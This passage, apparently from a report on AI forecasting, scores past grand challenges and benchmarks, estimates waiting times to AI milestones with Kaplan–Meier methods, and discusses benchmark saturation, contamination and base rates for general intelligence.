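| Self-organising systems, which learn by reading and watching | Moderate progress | Partly met |
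| Self-replicating systems, such as a factory in space that builds most of its own parts | A little progress | Open |
| Sharing knowledge and know-how | Framework in place | Partly met |

Only chess clearly met the 2018 deadline. How we score some of the other challenges depends on whether we use Reddy's original wording or his later judgments. In 1988 he wanted cars that would cut the death rate from accidents by 80 to 90 percent. US deaths per mile driven fell by 51 percent from 1988 to 2018, and Mani gives part of the credit to airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving. But in his 2019 talk Reddy said the challenge was decided in 2005, when driverless cars finished a desert course.

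In his 2019 agenda, Reddy made the translation goal harder by calling for speech translation among the top 100 languages with less than 5 percent error. By 2021 phone apps could interpret conversations in dozens of languages, though slang and medical notes still caused trouble.

His examples of self-organising systems were a machine that could read a first-year physics textbook and answer questions about it, and one that could assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic. In 2019 he counted an exam version of the textbook challenge as achieved, because the program Aristo had scored over 90 percent on a New York science exam. That exam was for eighth-graders, and Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

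Mani proposed ten new challenges for the 2020s, including a nursing home where robots and smart devices do 90 percent of the care and a program that repeatedly wins the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. The decade is not over, so the unmet challenges are not yet failures.

### Gray's goals of 1999

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, set twelve goals in his Turing Award lecture. He thought a good goal should have a simple test of success, which makes his list easier to score than the other two, though many of the scores are still rough.

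| Goal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a system grow a millionfold just by adding machines | Partly met: supercomputers have over a million processor cores, but much of their software needs special design |
| Win the imitation game 30 percent of the time | Met, 2025 |
| Hear as well as a native speaker | Met on one telephone test, 2017 (disputed) |
| Speak as well as a native speaker | Met for reading short texts aloud, about 2017 (disputed) |
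| Recognise objects and motion as well as a person | Partly met |
| Record and retrieve everything a person sees and hears | Partly met: storage is cheap enough, but retrieval is unreliable |
| Answer questions about text, music, art and film as well as an expert | Partly met |
| Make a distant event feel like being there | Partly met |
| Serve millions of people with one part-time administrator | Partly met: small teams can do it by relying on cloud companies' staff |
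| Build a provably secure system | Open |
| Keep a system's downtime under one second a century | Open |
| Replace a programming staff | Partly met: AI writes software from plain descriptions, but people still direct and check it |

Gray expected a machine to pass the Turing test within 50 years, so his forecast error is −24 years. By his account, the field was then still in an "AI winter", a period of low funding and expectations.

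His most precise goal was one second of downtime per century, which he mistakenly equated with "eight nines" of availability, or 99.999999 percent. Eight nines would allow about 32 seconds. He noted that well-run systems had gone from one nine to four in 45 years. At that rate they would reach eight nines in 2059, so it is no surprise that the goal is still open.

### The Fifth Generation, Cyc and RoboCup

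In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, which a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser describes as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted machines that could draw at least 100 million logical inferences a second, and hoped these would understand speech and translate between languages. The project built parallel computers and a programming language for them, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. It wound down in the early 1990s without producing intelligent machines, though researchers did not abandon that goal.

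Other researchers later met much of the speech and translation goal with statistical methods and neural networks, which had little to do with the project's logic programs. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude in 1992 that the goal would never be met.

The United States responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium, where Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. He wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write down everyday facts and rules. This was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 350 person-years. By the 2010s it had taken more than 1,000. Cyc had millions of entries and some commercial users by then, but it still could not learn most of what it needed by reading. Lenat's goal has since been partly met, mostly by language models, which have learned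 much of this everyday knowledge from text but are less reliable than a set of checked rules.

The goal of RoboCup, an annual robot football competition that began in 1997, is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions under official rules by 2050. No robot team is close, but the deadline has not passed, so the forecast error cannot be measured yet.

### Estimating the wait with open goals included

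RoboCup's goal is a censored goal, one that nobody has reached yet, so we know only that it takes longer than the time waited so far. Leaving such goals out brings back survivorship bias. Treating them as failures is also wrong, because some will succeed later. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both mistakes:

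1. For each goal, count the years from when someone set it to when a machine met it, or to 2026 if it is still open.
2. At each achievement time, count the goals still waiting just before it, and work out what share of them were not met then.
3. Multiply these shares together as time passes. The result is the estimated share of goals still unmet.
4. When an open goal reaches the end of its record, drop it from later counts without changing the estimate.

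S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over each time up to t at which goals were met, where d is the number met at that time and n is the number of unmet goals still being tracked just before it.

The example below uses ten goals. It counts chess and mathematics once each, from 1957, and treats partly met goals as open.

| Goal | Set in | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing as well as a native speaker | 1999 | Met, 2017 | 18 |
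| Imitation game | 1999 | Met, 2025 | 26 |
| Seeing as well as a person | 1999 | Open | More than 27 |
| Replacing a programming staff | 1999 | Open | More than 27 |
| RoboCup | 1997 | Open | More than 29 |
| Translating telephone | 1988 | Met, 2021 | 33 |
| Accident-avoiding car | 1988 | Open | More than 38 |
| Self-replicating systems | 1988 | Open | More than 38 |
| Chess champion | 1957 | Met, 1997 | 40 |
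| Important new theorem | 1957 | Met, 2026 | 69 |

The next table carries out the calculation.

| Years waited | Goals still waiting | Share not met then | Estimated share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 26 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 33 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.32 |
| 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between years 26 and 33, the number waiting falls from eight to five because three open goals drop out. Those three goals still made the shares in the first two rows larger.

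The estimated median is 40 years, the earliest time by which at least half the goals have been met. The median for the five achieved goals alone is 33 years. Counting all the open goals as met in 2026 would give a median of 31 years.

The median wait of 40 years changes little if several disputed scores are changed. It falls to 39 if the Robbins proof is counted as meeting the theorem goal. It stays at 40 if the translating telephone is counted as not yet reached, or if Gray's text-to-speech goal is added with a wait of 18 years.

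### Reasons for caution

The median is less stable than it looks, because only chess and the theorem remain after year 38 and the median depends on those two goals. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a 95 percent range of about 30 to 98 percent for the share of goals still unmet after 33 years.

The method also assumes that goals still open have the same prospects as those with longer records. Here, that means a self-replicating factory was as likely to succeed in its fortieth year as a chess program. This seems doubtful, because both goals that remain after year 38 involve only symbols, while three of the open ones require machines to act in the physical world.

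Like the six main milestones, the ten goals are not independent of one another. Of the five goals that machines have met, they met four between 2017 and 2026, with neural networks playing a central part. Mani reports that the AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly observed that many grand challenges are interconnected.

The people who write such lists tend to be optimists. Richard Bellman mocked this in his 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, advising would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." Like RAND's science panel, optimists leave out goals they consider impossible, which makes the estimated wait too short for AI goals in general. But people who set grand challenges also leave out easy goals that researchers might meet in a year or two, which has the opposite effect. The lists don't show which effect is larger.

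How long a goal takes also depends on how many people work on it. On 10 November 2026 a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof of the first half of another Millennium Prize problem, on the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that with ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s". He thinks the second half, for which no similar groundwork exists, is probably far off.

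## Shorter intervals since 2012

The 40-year median wait comes from goals set before 2000. Most newer goals are benchmarks, which machines have often mastered within a few years. If machines really are meeting goals faster now, a base rate from the older record overestimates how long new goals will take. But people also choose, time and score recent goals differently, which can make the wait look shorter than it is.

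The table gives the years from each benchmark's launch to human-level performance, or to saturation where there is no agreed human score.

| Benchmark | Task | Launched | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 2011 | About 90 percent in 2019, close to people's 92 | 8 |
| GLUE | Nine language tasks | April 2018 | Passed the human score in mid-2019 | About 1 |
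| SuperGLUE | Eight harder language tasks | May 2019 | Passed the human score around January 2021 | 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Inferring the rule behind a grid puzzle | November 2019 | 75.7 to 87.5 percent in December 2024, depending on computing power, against a target of 85 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 90.0 percent in December 2023, against an estimated 89.8 for experts | 3.3 |
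| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in real software | October 2023 | OpenAI declared the main version uninformative in February 2026 | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over 100 subjects | January 2025 | 61.4 percent on the text-only part in September 2026, against about 90 for experts | More than 1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 90.4 percent by July 2026 | At most 1.3 |
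| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | July 2025 | From about 5 percent to 97.6 on a corrected set in September 2026 | 1.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning the rules of small games by playing | March 2026 | 62.7 or 99.9 percent in September 2026, depending on the setup | 0.5 or open |

Only Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI-1 clearly lasted longer than four years. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to identify what "it" refers to. This takes the same everyday knowledge of sizes as understanding Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen.

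Some of these scores are not comparable. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors affecting 42 percent of its problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. The text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam leaves out the 13 percent of questions that need a picture. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives a newer score of 74.2 percent, taken from Anthropic's own table for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model could use tools.

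The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the organisation's standard harness, while EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports 99.9 percent with a "Provider Adapter". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 7.8 percent when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI ran it with settings that kept the reasoning.

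François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects a harness built for the test. His objection is reasonable because Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions a machine takes, so it is not the share of games solved. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the machine's, squared and capped at 1. A machine that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the human would score about 63 percent, close to Astra's standard result. The human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so a machine could match an average player and still score well below 100 percent. Squaring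 also makes progress look more sudden, because a machine that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score.

### Studies of many benchmarks

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, observe that machines used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on benchmarks, but "just a few years" on newer ones. The GLUE paper had described solving its benchmark as beyond the methods of the time, but the benchmark saturated within a year. The comparison is based on a chart of popular benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about less popular ones.

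A much larger study gives a less tidy picture. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only 51 percent had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time into three groups by shape:

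| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43 |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35 |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22 |

A curve may flatten because machines have reached the ceiling, methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest, and its shape alone doesn't show which. Ott and colleagues also estimate that their source captured only about a third of record-setting results. The study is evidence that scores on many benchmarks level off quickly, but not that machines usually master those benchmarks quickly.

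Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested 60 text benchmarks for saturation by checking whether the top five models' scores were too close to separate. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

A value near 1 means that the scores are practically tied. The standard error is calculated as if a test with n questions had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. A test with 2,500 questions therefore counts as having 50. On such a test, if the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 80, R² is 2 and the index is 0.14, which is low. If the fifth-best scores 88, the index is 0.90, which is very high.

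By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That number depends heavily on the adjustment. With all 2,500 questions counted, the index for scores of 90 and 88 percent drops from 0.90 to 0.006. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their sample, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The index can also be high when all the top models do equally badly, so the 29 may include tests that machines have not mastered.

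About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. This suggests that newer tests saturate faster, because the gap should be much wider if every test took many years to saturate. But Akhtar and colleagues chose mostly benchmarks in current use, which leaves out many that researchers abandoned.

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says performance on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year. These figures are probably percentages of a human baseline, because the best published scores at the end of 2025 were only about 80 percent. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam.

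### Recent goals have had no time to be late

Right truncation can make waits appear to shorten even when progress hasn't sped up. Suppose every goal takes a whole number of years from 1 to 60, each equally likely. The true average wait is 30.5 years, regardless of when the goal was set. But by 2026, a goal set in 2012 can appear among the successes only if it took 14 years or less, so the expected wait among those successes is 7.5 years.

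| Year the goals were set | Met by 2026, percent | Average wait among those met, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 100 | 30.5 |
| 1996 | 50 | 15.5 |
| 2012 | 23 | 7.5 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3.5 |

The average wait falls almost ninefold from the first row to the last, although the goals are equally hard. Counting the share of goals met within a fixed time avoids this mistake. In this example, 23 percent of the goals from any year are met within 14 years, so the comparison correctly shows no change.

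Truncation alone can't explain the short waits for the ten benchmarks, because machines reached human level or saturation on most of them. If waits were still spread evenly over 60 years, machines would have met only a tenth of the goals set in 2020. But these ten tests are famous partly because machines did well on them. We can't estimate a base rate from their short waits without knowing how many comparable tests machines have yet to pass.

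### Tests built just beyond current systems

Turing and Shannon set their goals before any machine could seriously attempt them. Benchmark designers usually aim for a test that current systems fail but later ones might pass. In November 2026, for example, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work on which the best model scored 12 percent.

Humanity's Last Exam excluded every submitted question that AI models could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. The best model at launch scored 8.3 percent.

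This filter guarantees a low starting score, but models may still reach a high score quickly. Scores will also rise somewhat at first even if models don't improve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The designers remove the 50 or so it gets right. If the same model tries the remaining questions again, it will get about 25 right.

A benchmark's launch is a P3 date, so the right comparison for its two or three years is the six main milestones' median of 27 years from P3, not the 58.5 years from P1.

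### Leaked questions and faulty answers

A model's score can also rise without the model getting better at the skill a benchmark is meant to measure. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also found that at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models often failed these 138 problems, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. These faulty tests lower scores, which works against the increase from training on the problems.

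A model can benefit from knowing the format of a test even if nobody leaks the questions. ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with Witness, a private test of similar puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there, and did worse than it when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The creator of Witness says this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic did so.

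Keeping questions secret may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private. Forty of the 60 had documented faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answers. The faulty benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also nearly two years older on average, so the faults may not be the cause.

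Models with human-level scores can also have weaknesses that the tests miss. Kiela and colleagues report that models scoring above 90 percent on two standard tests of sentence meaning could not exceed 50 percent on later rounds of a harder test. People had written the harder test's questions to fool models, so the low scores show that weaknesses existed but not how often they would matter.

Five years later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to get four closely related questions right. The stricter rule would account for most of that drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. Still, A3 requires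 consistency, which a benchmark's headline score usually leaves out.

### Reasons to think the speed-up is real

Developers now add computing power much faster than the builders of chess machines did. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, compared with seven years in chess. Funding has grown too. ARPA committed $3 million a year to its whole speech programme in the 1970s, while The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* puts US investment in AI at $285.9 billion. If computing power and money limited progress on the older goals, more of both should shorten the time needed to reach newer ones.

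General models have also removed a cause of delay. Chinook, Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played one game, so progress on a game slowed when researchers neglected it, as they did checkers. A new language model can attempt a new test on the day of its release. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the record on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. Short waits are therefore more likely for any goal that such models can attempt. One advance can also end several waits at once, so these ten waits are no more independent than those for the six main milestones.

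The ARC-AGI series is the best evidence that machines are getting faster at mastering tests designed to resist them. The first version lasted five years and the second at most 16 months. On the third, Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's score rose from 0.43 to 7.8 percent between models released three months apart. The record then reached 30.2 percent in July 2026 and 62.7 percent in September. The 99.9 percent result doesn't inflate this trend, because it used an adapter and ARC Prize kept it separate from the standard harness's score. But the standard setup now lets a model keep notes, which may account for part of the rise.

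Other successors have lasted longer than the tests they replaced. SuperGLUE lasted about eight months longer than GLUE. Models have not yet matched experts on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be harder than MMLU. At launch, its designers thought models might pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, but the best score in February 2026 was 48.4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. Evaluators can therefore retire a test before models match experts on it, so a test's retirement should not count as an achievement.

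### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would use the same kinds of goal, time them from the same kind of starting point and follow each for the same number of years. The cases in this report allow a rough version with a seven-year limit. The older group contains goals whose formal tests date from before 2012. The newer group contains tasks that the 2016 survey listed before their outcomes were known. Alexander scored them in 2023.

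| Kind of goal | Older goals met within seven years | 2016 tasks met by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 of 3: translation, conversation, Winograd schemas | 5 of 10 |
| Perception and speech | 1 of 3: ARPA's speech targets, but not Switchboard or object recognition | 3 of 5 (two disputed) |
| Games | 0 of 3: checkers, chess, Go | 1 of 7 |
| Physical tasks | 1 of 2: the desert race for driverless cars, but not RoboCup | 0 of 3 |
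| **Total** | 2 of 11 (18 percent) | 9 of 25 (36 percent) |

The share of goals met within seven years doubled, a much smaller change than the fall in intervals from decades to two or three years suggests. Without the two disputed successes, the share for the newer goals is 28 percent. The difference could also be due to chance, since the older group would have a share this low about one time in four if all 36 goals had equal prospects. Nearly all the improvement is in language and perception, with little in games and none in physical tasks.

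The two groups still don't match perfectly. The older one includes championship chess and Go, while the survey deliberately mixed hard tasks with some that researchers expected soon, which probably exaggerates the speed-up. But the table may understate how quickly machines now meet goals in mathematics and programming. It leaves out both subjects because the older group has no matching tests, and the scoring ends in 2023, before most of the recent gains in them.

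A stronger study would take every benchmark launched in two years, such as 2010 and 2020, including those that researchers soon abandoned, and count the benchmarks on which machines matched people within five years. It would use the same standard of human performance throughout and allow for changes in the questions. Ott and colleagues recorded when scores improved but lacked human scores for most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues compared tests of different ages at a single point in time instead of following them from launch.

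## What the record implies for general intelligence

If the wait for general intelligence began with Turing's 1950 paper, it had lasted 76 years by 2026. None of the six main milestones took that long to go from a published goal to matching people in a test. The longest wait was 75 years, for conversation. Any forecast that puts general intelligence after 2026 therefore implies a wait, counted from 1950, with no precedent among the six.

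### When the wait began

Turing (1950) hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This gives the P1 date. He did not say when this would happen, and his forecast for 2000 covered only five minutes of typed conversation. He also left out physical work, noting that a machine without limbs could obey only fairly intellectual orders, such as to do its homework.

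Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that ten people study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They hoped for a significant advance toward at least one of these goals that summer, but gave no date for achieving them all. They also thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than of computing power, which now looks doubtful given how much power the later milestones took.

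Herbert Simon came closer to naming a date in his 1957 lecture with Allen Newell, when he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. He had little evidence. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reproduces, he mentions a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O and another that found proofs of theorems, and he warns that such examples were still very few. His better-known prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, is from 1960, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, the year of a book that repeats it.

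In 1959 I. J. Good, who later wrote about programming Go, guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. That meant sometime between 1972 and 1989.

General intelligence has no P3 date because researchers have never agreed on a test for it. The term "artificial general intelligence" is also recent. According to Timelines Wiki, Mark Gubrud was probably the first to use it, in a 1997 discussion of automated weapons production.

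### The early forecasts

The table lists early forecasts with dates. Each error is measured from the later end of the forecast's range and is a minimum, assuming machines had not reached general intelligence by 2026.

| Forecast | Year made | Predicted date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1959 | 1972 to 1989 | At least +37 |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | At least +46 |
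| Good: a machine that can design better machines | 1962 | 1978 | At least +48 |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000 | At least +26 |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | At least +22 |
| Michie's survey, estimated median | 1972 | About 2014 | At least +12 |
| Moravec: human-level computers | 1988 | 2010 | At least +16 |

In his 1962 forecast, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build the equivalent of a baby for many times the cost. For slightly more, they could build a baby Newton, educate it, and have it design its successor. He put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, so the remaining wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

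Good's later forecasts were for an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. That is a higher standard than general intelligence, but judging his forecasts by general intelligence instead would reduce his errors only if machines had already achieved it.

The 67 computer scientists surveyed by the British AI researcher Donald Michie in 1972 made better predictions than the famous individuals did. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said later. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median prediction was about 2014. The largest group was right if no computer had reached that level by 2022. Michie did not ask how confident people were, so the results give guesses and firm convictions equal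 weight.

The table leaves out the most quoted forecast, the "three to eight years" that Life magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives several other reasons to distrust it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said the reporter described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory never showed him the robot working. The article claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon on its own for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

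Minsky's account is not fully reliable either. He later said that around 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was optimistic but still much longer than eight years.

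Dated forecasts also overstate how optimistic the field was, because sceptics seldom named a year. In 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that computers would soon do much more. Pierce asked, "How long do we have to wait?" and "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The table can't include either remark because neither gives a date. After about 1973, even optimists mostly stopped giving dates. One collection of 65 published forecasts has only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power.

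### The chance of success after 70 years

The past waits can supply a forecast only through a conditional probability, because general intelligence has already gone unmet for so long. After t years of waiting, the chance of success in the next n years is

1 − S(t + n) / S(t),

where S(t) is the share of comparable goals still unmet after t years. Suppose 40 out of 100 goals are unmet after 70 years and 30 are unmet after 80. A goal that has reached year 70 then has a 1 − 30/40, or 25 percent, chance of being met in the next ten years.

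The six main milestones took 49, 51, 52, 65, 70 and 75 years. General intelligence has gone unmet for 71 years if we count from the Dartmouth proposal. Only one of the six took longer than that, and it took 75 years, so the formula gives a 100% probability of general intelligence by 2030. If we count from Turing's paper, the wait is already 76 years. None of the six took that long, so S(76) is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero.

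The table gives Kaplan–Meier estimates of the chance of general intelligence by 2031, with and without the goals that are still open. Including those goals should improve the estimate.

| Goals used | Counting from 1957 (69 years) | From 1955 (71 years) | From 1950 (76 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main milestones, all counted as met | 50 percent | 100 percent | No estimate |
| The same, plus six other goals, four of them open | 50 percent | 100 percent | No estimate |
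| Six main milestones, with the three disputed results counted as open | 0 percent | 50 percent | No estimate |
| Six main milestones by the strictest rule, A3 | 0 percent | 0 percent | No estimate |

The other six goals in the second row are championship checkers, Simon and Newell's theorem, robot football, the accident-avoiding car, the self-replicating factory and replacing a programming staff. Adding them doesn't change the result for goals still open after 70 years. Four of the six are open, but they date from 1988 or later, so they drop out of the count by year 38. A goal set in 1999, for example, won't be 70 years old until 2069. The other two were met by year 69.

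In the third and fourth rows, only conversation and translation were still unmet after year 69. The 50 percent in the third row means that machines met only one of those two goals. Moving the start by two years, from Simon's lecture to the Dartmouth proposal, changes the result from 0 to 50 percent. None of these figures can be used as a forecast.

A forecaster has to add an assumption to get a usable number. The simplest is that an open goal has the same chance of being met every year, however long the wait so far. The yearly rate is then the number of goals met divided by the total years spent waiting for all the goals, met or unmet, and the chance of success within n years is 1 − e^(−rate × n). For the twelve goals in the second row, the waits added up to 605 years by 2026, and machines had met eight of the goals.

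| Record used | Goals met | Combined years of waiting | Yearly rate, percent | Chance by 2036, percent | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve goals, whole period | 8 | 605 | 1.3 | 12 | 2078 |
| Twelve goals, before 2012 | 2 | 503 | 0.4 | 4 | About 2200 |
| Twelve goals, since 2012 | 6 | 102 | 5.9 | 44 | 2038 |
| Six main milestones, rule A3 | 2 | 391 | 0.5 | 5 | About 2160 |

The assumption that a goal has the same chance of being reached every year fits the past poorly. If it were true, some of the six main milestones should have come early, but none took less than 49 years. The rate also rose about fifteenfold after 2012, though part of that rise comes from choosing famous goals, and the fairer comparison over seven years shows only a doubling. The 44 percent figure is therefore probably too high for an ordinary goal, and the 12 percent figure is probably too low if the recent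 pace continues.

### Is general intelligence a goal like the others?

These percentages apply to general intelligence only if it belongs in the same reference class as the other goals. The historical case for including it is good. Turing and Shannon set some of those goals, and McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal. They saw chess, language and learning as parts of one problem.

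Early AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. The Computer History Museum says people had treated chess as a mark of intelligence since the eighteenth century, when crowds marvelled at a chess-playing automaton that turned out to be a fake.

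As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess. Shannon had written in 1950 that a solution to chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. Hofstadter narrowed his concept, deciding in 1996 that chess did not require thought.

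This history is the best argument for leaving general intelligence out of the class of past AI milestones. Machines met the older goals with methods that worked on only one task, so each success gave little evidence about the next. Someone who took the 1997 chess victory as a sign that general intelligence was near would have been badly wrong.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language is different. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), he calls it an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a machine that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. Turing had suggested a similar route, which was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one would teach a child. He knew that many people wanted to start with something abstract, like chess, and he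 thought researchers should try both.

One objection is that people once said much the same about chess. Another is that language and reasoning are separable in humans, since some people who lose their speech after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. The evidence so far favours him on breadth, because one language model can translate, write software and solve research problems in mathematics, while Deep Blue could only play chess. This does not show that the same method will produce every remaining skill, and the results for robots handling cloth suggest that it may not.

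A second objection is that general intelligence requires every important skill, not just one such as chess, so it will arrive only when the last of them does. Even the six main milestones were not all met until 2025, 80 years after Turing first raised computer chess. Suppose general intelligence requires ten skills, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date. The chance of having all ten by then is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) if the skills are independent, but 80 percent if one advance brings them all.

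The force of this objection depends on how closely the skills are linked. They are more closely linked now than in the days of Chinook and Deep Blue, because recent models improve at many things at once. But progress is still uneven. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra, collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), range from 97.6 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 72.6 percent on computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps between the scores don't measure gaps in skill, but the scores show that a model can be near the ceiling on one test and far from it on another.

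The lack of an agreed test for general intelligence is a weaker objection. Machine translation also lacked one, yet its first credible demonstration has a usable date. But people disagree about whether general intelligence has been achieved at all, and without a test nobody can settle that disagreement.

General intelligence thus looks more like the A3 versions of the six milestones, which also require a machine to work under many conditions, than like the goals that machines met with narrow methods. By that comparison, the chance of reaching it by 2036 is about 5 percent. Someone who thinks that general models have linked the skills has a reason to use the rate since 2012 instead, which gives a figure closer to 44 percent. Choosing between these figures requires a judgment about how current models work, and the dates of past milestones aren't enough to make it.

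### Surveys and recent forecasts

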